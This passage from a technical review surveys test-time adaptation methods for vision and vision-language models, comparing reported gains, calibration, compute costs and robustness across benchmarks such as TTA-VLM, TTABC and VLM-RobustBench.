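Tent's gain was 4.8 points on the model with the lowest error before adaptation and between −0.1 and 1.9 points on the others. This reverses the pattern among Rusak and colleagues' convolutional networks, where better starting models gained less. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to how trustworthy the models' confident predictions were. At the same entropy, the self-supervised models had a higher loss than the supervised one, so making them more confident helped less.

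AWS, Han and colleagues' own method, improved the supervised model by 16.4 points and iBOT by 19.9. It pulls together the features of images that share a likely label and keeps them close to the original model's features. It also trains the adapted and original models on each other's predictions. Its large gains on iBOT and DINO show that adaptation could improve these models, even though Tent failed on them. MoCo, which started with the highest error, gained less even with AWS.

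Rusak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a smaller transformer trained by DINO. They continued training it on the corrupted images with DINO's objective instead of minimising entropy. The mCE fell from 62.3 to 51.8 when they adapted only the affine layers, which scale and shift the features, and to 43.5 when they adapted every weight. For the plain ResNet-50, adapting only the affine layers worked best. Following this usual practice for convolutional networks can therefore make a transformer look less adaptable than it is.

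The self-supervised comparison provides little evidence about scale because all four of Han and colleagues' models have the same number of parameters. Averaging class features is also a simple way to build a classifier, so some of the difference may come from the classifier rather than from pretraining without labels. The comparison does show that a pretrained model can be better because it leaves fewer errors to correct or because it provides better signals for correcting them.

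### How severe and how uniform the shift is

An average over a benchmark also hides conditions in which adaptation isn't worth doing. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) examined one network on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Tent's benefit grew with severity. It raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9% at severity 1, removing 30% of the errors, and from 56.5% to 81.4% at severity 5, removing 57%.

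Tent did worse than the frozen model in six of the 75 conditions, and BN adaptation did worse in seven. These conditions were mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the frozen model was already at least 90% accurate. Tent lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on the mildest brightness change. It raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0% on the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5.

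A stronger frozen model might handle more conditions the way this one handled mild fog, so adaptation would help only under severe shifts. Rusak and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their more robust networks, where most of the gains came at severities 4 and 5. However, Guha Majumdar and Saha tested only one network, and BN adaptation alone accounted for 12.2 points of Tent's average 13.3-point gain. Since BN adaptation did not help the Instagram-trained ResNeXt101, the pattern Guha Majumdar and Saha found may not hold for models with broad pretraining.

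The shift also has to be reasonably uniform for adaptation to help. Rusak and colleagues tested a tumour-detection network on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Entropy minimisation raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 91.6%, and BN adaptation alone raised it to 88.0%. On microscope images of cells from many different experimental batches mixed together, accuracy fell from 29.7% to 29.4%. A new scanner changes every image in much the same way, so one correction can fit them all, but no single correction fits dozens of small shifts in one stream.

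### How many test pictures the model receives

Gradient-based methods change the model a little with each batch, so a short test can underestimate them. In *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026) report results for streams of very different lengths. They trained networks on one labelled domain after another. Before training on each new domain, they adapted the network in a single pass to unlabelled pictures from that domain, then measured its accuracy on those pictures.

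The table gives median accuracy over up to 18 adaptation methods for the ResNets and 13 for the vision transformer, ViT-B/16. "ResNet" refers to a small ResNeXt for the two corrupted CIFAR-100 tests and a ResNet-50 for the rest. Imagenette consists of ten ImageNet classes.

| New domain | Unlabelled pictures | ResNet accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, severe corruptions | about 390 | 19.3 → 75.1 | 93.0 → 93.2 |
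| CIFAR-100, five severe corruptions | 1,000 | 32.7 → 69.2 | 67.0 → 68.2 |
| CIFAR-100, new subclasses | 1,000 | 43.8 → 44.7 | 54.1 → 54.6 |
| DomainNet styles | up to 2,000 | 24.4 → 39.7 | 53.7 → 53.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C, 15 corruptions | 5,000 | 45.8 → 68.7 | 64.2 → 68.2 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 20,000 | 16.2 → 40.7 | 48.7 → 58.3 |

The ResNets gained almost 56 points from 390 pictures. This is plausible because BN statistics can be estimated from few pictures. Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 beat its frozen version with about eight. The transformer has no such statistics to replace and has to improve mainly through updates. At 64 pictures per batch, it gets about six batches from 390 pictures and more than 300 from 20,000.

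Its largest gain, 9.6 points, came with the longest stream. On corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, adaptation removed 4% of its errors with 1,000 pictures and 11% with 5,000. These rows also differ in dataset and corruption, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of stream length. But Li Combeau and colleagues also report that the transformer's gains increase with the number of unlabelled pictures or updates. In Rusak and colleagues' online test, EfficientNet-L2 kept improving as it processed more data from the new domain. A gain near zero after a few hundred pictures is therefore weak evidence that a large model won't benefit from adaptation. The results from longer streams are the relevant ones for a plant that photographs thousands of parts a day.

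More images do not help with every shift. The transformer did not improve on DomainNet's styles with up to 2,000 images, and neither backbone gained a full point when the classes contained new kinds of objects, such as a different species under the same broad label.

The frozen transformer beat the adapted ResNet in four of the six tests and lost in the two with corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The transformer differs from the ResNets in both architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show that scale caused the advantage. After adaptation, the ResNets lost an average of 25 to 28 points of accuracy on the domain they had last learned with labels, mostly because all domains shared the new BN statistics, while the transformer lost at most 2.2 points. If the plant's dim and well-lit cameras feed the same classifier, a model that gains less from adaptation but loses little accuracy on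 earlier domains could be the better choice.

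## Benchmarks on CLIP and SigLIP

If pretraining on web data makes adaptation unnecessary, the effect should show up in CLIP. Its weights are public, and researchers can apply it to new classes without retraining it, so much of the recent work on TTA starts from it.

CLIP turns the cosine similarities between a picture's embedding $f_I(x)$ and the class phrases' embeddings $t_y$ into probabilities:

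$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_I(x),t_y)/\gamma\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\cos(f_I(x),t_{y'})/\gamma\big)}$$

The temperature $\gamma$ is set during pretraining to about 0.01, a value low enough to make CLIP sensitive to small differences in similarity. If a picture has a similarity of 0.25 with "bolt" and 0.24 with "screw", the probabilities are 73% and 27%. If dim light lowers the first similarity by 0.02, the two probabilities swap, and a correction of the same size swaps them back.

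Frozen CLIP still loses a lot of accuracy under distribution shift. In tests by Huang and colleagues, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet images, an average of 57.2% on the four natural-shift sets, and 25.5% on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

### Four encoders under one protocol

Researchers proposing new methods for CLIP have often copied baseline results from earlier papers that used different prompts or checkpoints. Sheng and colleagues therefore ran 15 methods on 15 datasets in one codebase, called TTA-VLM. Eight methods adapt to one image at a time, using 64 views of it, and seven learn from the stream of images. All start from the same prompt, "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

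They also tested the single-picture methods on SigLIP, a Google model that, like CLIP, compares pictures with phrases. SigLIP is trained to judge each picture-phrase pair separately, whereas CLIP is trained to pick the matching phrase from several. The version they tested has the same type of image encoder as CLIP ViT-B/16, so the two differ mainly in their pretraining method and data.

The table gives average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and the four natural-shift sets. MTA searches for the densest cluster among the views' embeddings, and TPS shifts the class embeddings instead of tuning the prompt.

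| Accuracy, five ImageNet sets (%) | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 44.2 | 50.7 | 59.1 | 69.0 |
| TPT | 47.2 | 53.1 | 62.4 | 69.9 |
| MTA | 47.2 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 73.0 |
| TPS | 47.0 | 54.9 | 63.2 | 73.4 |
| ZERO | 47.5 | 55.8 | 63.8 | 73.5 |

TPT adds 3.0 points to CLIP's ResNet-50 but only 0.9 to SigLIP, while ZERO adds 3.3 and 4.5. SigLIP therefore still had plenty of errors that a method could correct without labels, and better pretraining had not used up most of the benefit. ZERO cuts the error rate by 6% for the ResNet-50, 12% for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 14% for SigLIP.

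TPT may have done badly on SigLIP because of its settings. Sheng and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers recommended, mostly for CLIP. Unlike ZERO, TPT has a learning rate, and the best value depends on the model. Even on CLIP, Huang and colleagues found that TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A ranged from 47.4% to 52.7% depending on the learning rate, compared with 47.9% for the frozen model.

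Among single-image methods, ZERO leads TPT, which dates from 2022, by 0.3 points on the ResNet-50 and by 3.6 points on SigLIP. Sheng and colleagues' conclusion that newer methods have improved little on TPT therefore holds for single-image methods on the ResNet-50, but less so on SigLIP.

### How much of the gain comes from ImageNet-A

ZERO raises SigLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 45.1% to 61.8%. This one set accounts for three quarters of ZERO's total gain on SigLIP, while accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch doesn't improve at all. Leaving out ImageNet-A and averaging the other four sets gives a less dramatic picture:

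| Share of errors removed, without ImageNet-A | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 5% | 4% | 6% | 3% |
| MTA | 5% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| TPS | 4% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| ZERO | 4% | 8% | 8% | 6% |

In percentage points, all four methods gain less on SigLIP than on CLIP ViT-B/16. ZERO's gain halves, from 2.9 to 1.4 points, and TPS's falls from 2.5 to 2.1. As a share of the errors the model makes without adaptation, MTA's gain is as large on SigLIP as on CLIP, and TPS's is slightly larger. These two methods gain fewer points on SigLIP because the better-pretrained model makes fewer errors for them to correct.

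The jump on ImageNet-A seems to come from the extra views. Sheng and colleagues ran DMN, which stores the features of earlier pictures, with one lightly altered view per picture and with a full batch of views. On CLIP ViT-B/16, DMN scored 48.1% on ImageNet-A with one view, barely above the frozen model's 47.8%, and 59.5% with the full batch. A crop can enlarge a small object or cut away a misleading background, which may be why the extra views help on these difficult photographs.

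ZERO also raises SigLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, from 75.7% to 77.6%, so part of the benefit is unrelated to distribution shift. Using several views of an image helps even when the image resembles the pretraining data, so broader pretraining coverage would not necessarily remove this part of the gain.

### Fine-grained classes

On the ten fine-grained datasets, which cover subjects such as car models, flowers and satellite images, single-picture adaptation helps SigLIP much less. ECALP, the last method in the table, links test pictures and class phrases in a graph and spreads labels between neighbours.

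| Accuracy, ten fine-grained sets (%) | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 55.8 | 59.9 | 63.7 | 73.9 |
| TPT | 57.8 | 60.4 | 64.9 | 74.1 |
| ZERO | 55.8 | 60.3 | 63.9 | 71.4 |
| ECALP | 59.4 | 63.5 | 68.0 | not tested |

Of the tested methods, only TPT improves SigLIP here, raising average accuracy from 73.89% to 74.12%, which removes less than 1% of its errors. ZERO loses 2.5 points on average, almost entirely because accuracy falls from 41.3% to 24.5% on satellite images and from 40.7% to 34.1% on aircraft. A crop of a satellite image may show too little of a river or motorway to identify it. MTA and TPS also lose accuracy on average, but without the satellite images they would gain about 0.4 points.

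Sheng and colleagues didn't test SigLIP with the stream-based methods, which work best on fine-grained classes with CLIP. The gain from ECALP, one of these methods, grows with the quality of the encoder, from 3.5 points on ResNet-50 (8% of the errors) to 4.2 points on ViT-B/16 (12%). The SigLIP results are good evidence that extra views of a single picture stop helping on these datasets, but they don't show whether learning from earlier pictures would still help.

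Tuning a model on labelled images beforehand can also reduce the gain from test-time adaptation. CoOp learns a better prompt from 16 labelled ImageNet images per class. With the ResNet-50, TPT adds 2.0 points to plain CLIP on the fine-grained datasets but only 0.9 to CoOp. Some overlap is expected because both methods adjust the prompt. TDA, which stores earlier images, adds 2.3 points to plain CLIP and 2.2 to CoOp. If the engineers at the plant had a prompt tuned on labelled images, that would be a reason to skip TPT but not TDA.

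RLCF, which uses a CLIP model to score the adapted model's answers, improves CLIP ViT-B/16 by 3.7 points on the ImageNet sets but makes SigLIP 4.5 points worse. SigLIP is more accurate than CLIP on these sets, so CLIP's feedback presumably pulls SigLIP towards worse answers. Any method that relies on a fixed outside teacher would have this problem once the adapted model becomes more accurate than the teacher.

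### The best method depends on the shift

TTABC, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, covers more than 20 methods and, unlike TTA-VLM, includes corruptions. The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16, with ImageNet-C at severity 5. OnZeta estimates how often each class occurs in the stream and adjusts its class representations as images arrive. DeYO is related to Tent but also checks how a prediction changes when it shuffles the image's patches.

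| Accuracy (%) | Natural shifts | Fine-grained sets | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 57.20 | 63.76 | 25.51 |
| TPT | 59.91 | 64.99 | 25.55 |
| TDA | 58.50 | 66.49 | 27.86 |
| TPS | 63.01 | 65.17 | 27.43 |
| OnZeta | 59.86 | 69.39 | 29.38 |
| DeYO | 57.86 | 64.33 | 34.98 |

The best result in each column removes between 13% and 16% of the frozen model's errors. Those figures are optimistic, because identifying the best of 20 methods requires labels. DeYO adds 9.5 points on corruptions but only 0.6 or 0.7 elsewhere. An engineer who didn't know which kind of shift to expect might choose OnZeta, which adds 2.7, 5.6 and 3.9 points.

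Huang and colleagues explain the pattern by how each shift changes the images. Noise and blur change the low-level statistics that normalisation layers process, so adjusting those layers helps. Fine-grained datasets contain unfamiliar classes, and a method can learn what these look like from earlier images. Sketches and paintings keep the familiar classes, so small changes to the class embeddings or a vote among views of an image can be enough.

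Averages over the corruptions hide some serious failures. ZERO raises accuracy on low-contrast pictures from 17.1% to 23.5% but lowers it on Gaussian noise from 13.3% to 3.8%. If the plant's problem is sensor noise, ZERO could make accuracy much worse, even though it worked best on natural shifts with SigLIP.

### Extra views or parameter updates

According to Huang and colleagues, adaptation improves CLIP mainly by using more evidence from the test images, such as extra views or information from earlier images, and changing parameters matters less. They varied the evidence and the parameter changes separately for TPT and TPS on ImageNet-A.

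Adding more views raised accuracy by 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. Keeping only the tenth of views with the most confident predictions, instead of all of them, raised TPT from 49.1% to 52.0% and TPS from 50.8% to 58.5%. Taking 20 gradient steps per image instead of one improved TPS by only 0.7 points. These results clearly support the claim for TPS. For TPT, the extra steps added 4.1 points, slightly more than the extra views did, but made it 15 times slower.

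ZERO reaches 56.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A without any gradient steps, while TPT needs about 20 per image to match it.

The choice of test set favours this conclusion, since extra views help far more on ImageNet-A than on the other sets. On corruptions, parameter updates matter. DeYO, which updates parameters, scores 35.0%, while ECALP, the best method that leaves them unchanged, scores 29.8%. The choice of images to learn from also matters. Tent, SAR and DeYO all adjust normalisation layers but use increasingly elaborate filters, and they score 26.9%, 31.6% and 35.0% respectively.

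Huang and colleagues also tested how misclassified views affect continual updates. They first let TPT carry its prompt changes from image to image instead of resetting the prompt. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 50.6% over the first 500 images to about 3% near the end of the stream. They then used the true labels to update it only on views that CLIP had classified correctly, and accuracy stayed at around 60% or above throughout. Accuracy remained fairly stable when they replaced a fifth of these views with misclassified ones, but collapsed within 1,000 images when they replaced half.

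The accuracies in the stable runs mean little by themselves, because the views were selected using the labels. It is more informative that the model collapses once somewhere between a fifth and a half of the views are misclassified. A better pretrained model should misclassify fewer views and so be further from collapse. That would fit Rusak and colleagues' finding that extra pretraining data made networks more tolerant of aggressive adaptation, though nobody has repeated the CLIP experiment with a stronger encoder.

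### Gains on larger encoders

The encoders in TTA-VLM differ in more than size. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have almost the same number of parameters, and the ResNet-50 has a different architecture. TTABC compares sizes more fairly, using CLIP's ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A. DoTA keeps a running estimate of each class's feature distribution.

| Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
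|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 21.8 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 47.9 |
| TPT | 23.9 | 31.4 | 33.1 | 52.1 |
| ZERO | 26.2 | 34.4 | 37.4 | 56.1 |
| DoTA | 28.0 | 36.7 | 39.7 | 58.4 |
| TPS | 29.2 | 35.8 | 39.8 | 58.4 |

All four methods improve accuracy by more points on ResNet-101 than on ResNet-50. ZERO's gain rises from 4.3 to 6.1 points, and the share of errors it removes rises from 6% to 9%. TPS's gain rises only from 7.4 to 7.5 points. Gains are larger still on ViT-B/16, where TPS removes 20% of the errors. Both ResNets have low accuracy before adaptation, and at low accuracy the absolute gain can still rise as the model improves.

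On corrupted images, some methods also add more points to the more accurate model. ECALP adds 2.8 points to the ResNet-50's 11.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C and 4.3 to ViT-B/16's 25.5%. The effect of BATCLIP, which updates the normalisation layers of both the image and text encoders, depends heavily on the architecture. It raises ViT-B/16 to 30.9% but cuts the ResNet-50 to 3.2%, and even on uncorrupted ImageNet images it lowers the ResNet-50 from 58.2% to 36.4%.

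Neither benchmark adapts ViT-L/14, the CLIP encoder that would best test the effect of size. The evidence on that encoder comes from developers testing their own methods. Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026) introduce SubTTA in *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*. The method aligns the main directions of variation in the image embeddings with those of the class phrases and discards the rest. They added it to frozen CLIP, Tent, BATCLIP and a fourth method, and report larger gains on ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 than on ViT-L/14. They think the weaker encoders have more misalignment for it to correct.

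This is evidence that one method brings a smaller absolute gain at ViT-L/14, but it doesn't show that the gain shrinks as a share of errors. On ViT-B/16, SubTTA raises accuracy on ImageNet-C by 7.6 points, from 24.5% to 32.2%, which removes 10% of the errors. A larger encoder that started at 40% would need to gain only 6 points to remove the same share of errors. The total gain from adaptation could also shrink more slowly than SubTTA's additional gain over other methods.

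### How well the results agree

The table compares gains over frozen CLIP ViT-B/16 reported by different groups. A method's developers have an incentive to make it look good, but independent benchmarkers can implement it badly.

| Gain (points) | Huang and colleagues | Sheng and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDA, fine-grained | 2.7 | 2.6 | – |
| ECALP, fine-grained | 4.3 | 4.2 | – |
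| OnZeta, fine-grained | 5.6 | 2.0 | – |
| BATCLIP, corruptions | 5.4 | – | 5.5 |
| ECALP, corruptions | 4.3 | – | 0.6 |
| ZERO, corruptions | −2.6 | – | 0.4 |

TDA and BATCLIP perform well across groups, but OnZeta, the best method on fine-grained sets in TTABC, does not. Huang and colleagues gave OnZeta seven prompt templates and frozen CLIP only one, which may explain part of OnZeta's larger gain. TPS also had an advantage in TTABC because it used class descriptions written by GPT-4. It gained 5.8 points there on the four natural-shift sets, compared with 4.6 in TTA-VLM, where it used the plain prompt.

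Better prompt wording also helps a frozen model. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella, Fuchs et al., 2025) reports an average of 65.2% for frozen ViT-B/16 with handwritten prompts on ImageNet and the ten fine-grained sets. TTABC's frozen average on the same eleven sets is 64.0% with the single standard prompt. The 1.2-point difference is about as large as TPT's gain on the fine-grained sets, and the better wording requires no extra computation at test time.

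SubTTA's lead over earlier methods also looks weaker when compared with TTABC's results. Zeng and colleagues found that SubTTA beats BATCLIP by 2.1 points on ImageNet-C, but they didn't include SAR or DeYO in their comparison. In TTABC, DeYO beats BATCLIP by 4.1 points. Since the two groups found nearly the same gain for BATCLIP, the older DeYO would probably beat SubTTA as well. *Local Margin Restoration* reports a larger gain on corrupted images than any in TTABC, but neither benchmark includes the method.

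The independent benchmarks therefore show the typical size of a gain more reliably than the exact ranking of methods. On natural shifts and fine-grained datasets, most methods that help CLIP ViT-B/16 add 1 to 6 points, and the largest gains depend partly on the prompts.

### Costs in calibration, time and memory

Suppose the plant sends every part that the classifier is less than 80% sure about to a human inspector. This works only if the model's confidence means what it should. Sheng and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ predictions into 20 bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

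$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{20}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. If a model is 90% confident in every prediction and gets 70% of them right, its ECE is 20%. In the table, calibration is measured on CLIP's ResNet-50, while time and memory are measured on ViT-B/16 with 1,000 ImageNet images.

| | ECE, fine-grained (%) | ECE, ImageNet sets (%) | Seconds | Memory (GB) |
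|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5.7 | 6.1 | 71 | 1.4 |
| C-TPT | 6.6 | 12.0 | 442 | 14.7 |
| TDA | 9.2 | 11.5 | 74 | 1.4 |
| TPT | 11.3 | 16.4 | 442 | 14.7 |
| MTA | 12.2 | 21.0 | 124 | 1.5 |
| TPS | 21.2 | 36.5 | 62 | 1.5 |
| ECALP | 32.2 | 53.0 | 78 | 1.4 |

Every method makes calibration worse. ECALP has the highest accuracy on the fine-grained sets and the worst calibration. C-TPT, a version of TPT with an extra term to protect calibration, worsens it least on those sets but gains less accuracy than TPT.

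Calibration worsens because the models become overconfident, as expected from methods that reward confident predictions. On ordinary ImageNet images, the frozen ResNet-50 is well calibrated, with an ECE of 2.0%, but TPS raises it to 28.6%. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards could reduce some of this error without changing the predicted labels, but choosing the scale normally requires labelled images from the new setting.

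Overconfidence also makes unfamiliar objects harder to detect. Sheng and colleagues removed half the classes from each fine-grained dataset's list and checked whether confidence still separated pictures of listed classes from the rest. Frozen CLIP scored 66.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the single-picture methods scored 0.6 to 4.1 points lower. They ran these tests only on the ResNet-50, so the results may not hold for larger encoders.

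Time and memory use vary widely between methods. DynaPrompt, which tunes several prompts at once, takes 1,157 seconds and 43 GB for the same 1,000 pictures. Huang and colleagues measured 21 seconds per picture for DiffTPT, which generates its extra views with a separate diffusion model, and about 0.10 to 0.15 seconds for most methods that don't update parameters. Small differences in such timings are unreliable, since Sheng and colleagues' test showed TPS running faster than the frozen model it adapts.

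The computation required affects the choice between a better encoder and an adapted one. ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches and ViT-B/32 into 49, so ViT-B/16 needs roughly four times the computation per image. Methods that use 64 views run the encoder 64 times per image. On the five ImageNet sets, frozen ViT-B/16 scores 59.1% and the best adapted ViT-B/32 scores 56.3% using 64 views, so the better frozen encoder is more accurate and needs less computation.

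On the fine-grained datasets, ViT-B/32 with ECALP scores 63.5%, compared with 63.7% for frozen ViT-B/16. ECALP adds only about a tenth to the running time, so adapting the weaker encoder would take less compute to reach nearly the same accuracy. Frozen SigLIP beats every adapted CLIP model on both groups of datasets, and it shouldn't take much longer to run than ViT-B/16 because it uses the same type of encoder.

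### Streams with only a few classes

A frozen model classifies each picture separately, however much data it was pretrained on. If the last 50 parts on a production line were all hexagonal bolts, the model can't use that fact to classify the next part. Methods that process many test pictures together can, but most of them make assumptions about how many classes are present.

Zanella and colleagues tested what happens when those assumptions fail. TransCLIP tends to assume that all classes occur about equally often, while a method they call Dirichlet favours a small number of classes. Their own method, StatA, keeps the representation $\mu_k$ of class $k$ close to its phrase until there are enough pictures to move it:

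$$\mu_k=\beta_k v_k+(1-\beta_k)\,t_k,\qquad \beta_k=\frac{n_k}{n_k+1}$$

Here $t_k$ is the phrase's embedding, $v_k$ is the average embedding of the pictures currently assigned to the class, and $n_k$ is the number of those pictures. A class with no pictures keeps its phrase's embedding. With one picture, $v_k$ gets half the weight, and with nine it gets 90%. The table gives the change from frozen CLIP's 65.2% average over eleven datasets.

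| Pictures classified together | Classes present | Dirichlet | TransCLIP | StatA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1–4 | +3.3 | −26.3 | +5.1 |
| 64 | 5–25 | +2.2 | −22.5 | +2.2 |
| 1,000 | 25–50 | −20.0 | −3.3 | +4.5 |
| Whole dataset | all | −35.7 | +5.1 | +4.7 |

TransCLIP and Dirichlet each work well in the conditions they were designed for but greatly reduce performance in others. StatA always improves performance on average, and it adds 15 seconds to the five minutes CLIP needs to process 50,000 images.

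Zanella and colleagues also streamed the images in batches of 128. When the classes were only loosely grouped in time, TDA gained 2.5 points and StatA gained 1.7. When all images of one class arrived before the next class began, TDA's gain fell to 1.4 points and StatA's rose to 3.8.

Huang and colleagues found that most CLIP methods stayed close to the frozen model on such streams and got worse as the grouping became stronger. In their most extreme stream, with one class at a time, StatA reached 53.5% and a newer method called MOON reached 71.0%. TTABC and MOON share two authors, so another group still needs to test that result. The benefit also depends on the order of the pictures. If the plant mixes its parts at random before they reach the camera, recent pictures are little help in predicting the next part.

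## Multimodal language models and object detectors

CLIP can only choose from a list of phrases, but a multimodal language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. The plant's engineers could ask it whether the bolt in a picture is cracked. Most such models join a vision encoder like CLIP's to a language model pretrained on huge amounts of text. If pretraining at this scale made image corruption harmless, TTA would have little left to correct.

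### Does the damage shrink with model size?

Piórczyński and colleagues write that multimodal language models degrade substantially under corruption "regardless of model scale" and cite several benchmarks. Two of those benchmarks can't test the claim. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 open models of around 7 billion parameters and four proprietary models of undisclosed size. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar mix on 40 types of corruption. On a reduced version of that second test, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 62.2% for GPT-4o, from 79.7% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 78.7% to 71.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The proprietary models aren't immune to corruption, but without knowing their sizes we can't learn anything about scale from the comparison.

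A third benchmark, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), does compare model sizes within a family. It alters pictures in 133 ways, from mild blur to severe distortion. The table shows results on 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding. *VLM-RobustBench* reports the average loss as a share of the accuracy that the picture adds, and the table converts this back into points.

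| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | Average loss (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 88.4 | 1.9 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 90.2 | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30 billion | 90.7 | 1.7 | 29.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4 billion | 86.3 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 8 billion | 89.1 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 14 billion | 86.6 | 2.7 | 29.4 |
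| Molmo2 | 4 billion | 88.5 | 2.4 | 33.1 |
| Molmo2 | 8 billion | 88.4 | 2.1 | 33.9 |

In all three families, the largest model has a smaller average loss than the smallest, but the difference is at most 0.8 points, or about seven questions. The largest loss, which always comes from a severe resampling of the picture, doesn't shrink consistently as model size increases. Piórczyński and colleagues are right that models of every tested size lose accuracy, but the benchmark results are consistent with a small benefit from size. The benchmark also covers a narrow range of model sizes. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so in computation it is closer to the smallest model than to a much larger one.

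Only some corruptions lowered scores substantially. Severe JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' scores by 0.3 points on average, while severe elastic distortion lowered them by 25.3. Extra computation before answering didn't help much. The versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length lost 1.8 points at 4 billion parameters and 3.0 at 8 billion, about the same as or slightly more than the versions that answer directly.

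A small loss in accuracy can also mean that a model hardly uses the picture. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, Qwen3-VL's average loss rose with size, from −0.5 points at 4 billion parameters to 2.1 at 30 billion. The picture adds only 7.1 points to the smallest model's accuracy, compared with 17.0 for the largest, so the largest has more accuracy to lose.

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar across 13 models. The model that was most accurate on clean images, a Qwen2.5-VL, scored 66.7% on them and lost 11.5 points under corruption, the largest drop. The least accurate model scored 35.2% and lost 4.1 points. These losses are larger than is typical because the researchers kept only questions on which corruption changed the answers of three small models.

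### An affine correction for visual tokens

Piórczyński and colleagues tried to recover some of this loss in InternVL3-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Ovis2-4B. They used RealWorldQA, a set of 765 multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes such as roads, and applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the images at the highest severity.

In all three models, the vision encoder turns a picture into a sequence of patch embeddings, and a further component converts them into visual tokens, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. The adaptation method leaves every parameter frozen and changes only the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. It applies the map

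$$T(x)=\mu_{\text{src}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{src}}}{\sigma_{\text{tgt}}}\,(x-\mu_{\text{tgt}})$$

to each feature $x$ of each visual token. Here $\mu_{\text{src}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{src}}$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation on clean pictures, stored in advance, and $\mu_{\text{tgt}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{tgt}}$ are those on the corrupted pictures seen so far.

This is the idea behind BN adaptation, applied to networks without BN layers. In the earlier dim-light example, the map turns the dimmed value of 1.5 back into 3, the value from the well-lit picture. Piórczyński and colleagues keep separate statistics for each position in the picture, so the top-left patch can get a different correction from the centre. But at a given position, the map is the same for every picture.

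Applying the full correction at layers throughout the encoder raised accuracy by 0.8 points for InternVL3 and 1.6 for Ovis2 but lowered it by 1.7 for Qwen2.5-VL. A second version used dynamic weighting, which corrects a layer more strongly the further its statistics have drifted from their clean values. It raised accuracy by 1.0 points for InternVL3, 1.6 for Ovis2 and 1.1 for Qwen2.5-VL, recovering 12%, 15% and 9% of the accuracy lost to corruption.

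Most of the gain came from corruptions that change the whole picture smoothly. With weighting, the average gain across the three models was 5.7 points for low contrast, 3.2 for defocus blur and 2.6 for fog. The gain was only 0.1 points for pixelation, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points for JPEG compression. The method might be worth trying if the plant's problem were a washed-out image, but it would do almost nothing for sensor noise.

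### Controls with more data and clean copies

Piórczyński and colleagues tested whether a simple map fitted during the stream might fail because its estimates are poor. They corrected a single layer using statistics gathered either during the stream or from the entire test set. The average gains were 0.9 to 1.3 points with the stream statistics and 1.0 to 1.3 with the full test set, so better estimates would hardly help.

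They then gave the method a clean copy of each corrupted picture, which no plant would have. Using 500 such pairs, they trained a small neural network to predict a token's clean activation from its corrupted one, and tested it on the other 265 pictures. Even at the best layer, the network recovered only 0.5 of the 5.8 points lost for InternVL3 (9%), 3.3 of 15.2 for Qwen2.5-VL (21%) and 2.5 of 10.7 for Ovis2 (24%). A linear regression on the same pairs lowered accuracy at most layers. Where it couldn't predict a detail, it returned an average, which blurred the representation further.

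The network's failure is informative because it could apply a different correction to every token, but it had no information from the rest of the image. If noise has hidden a crack in one patch, the neighbouring patches may show where the crack continues, but the activation of that patch alone may not.

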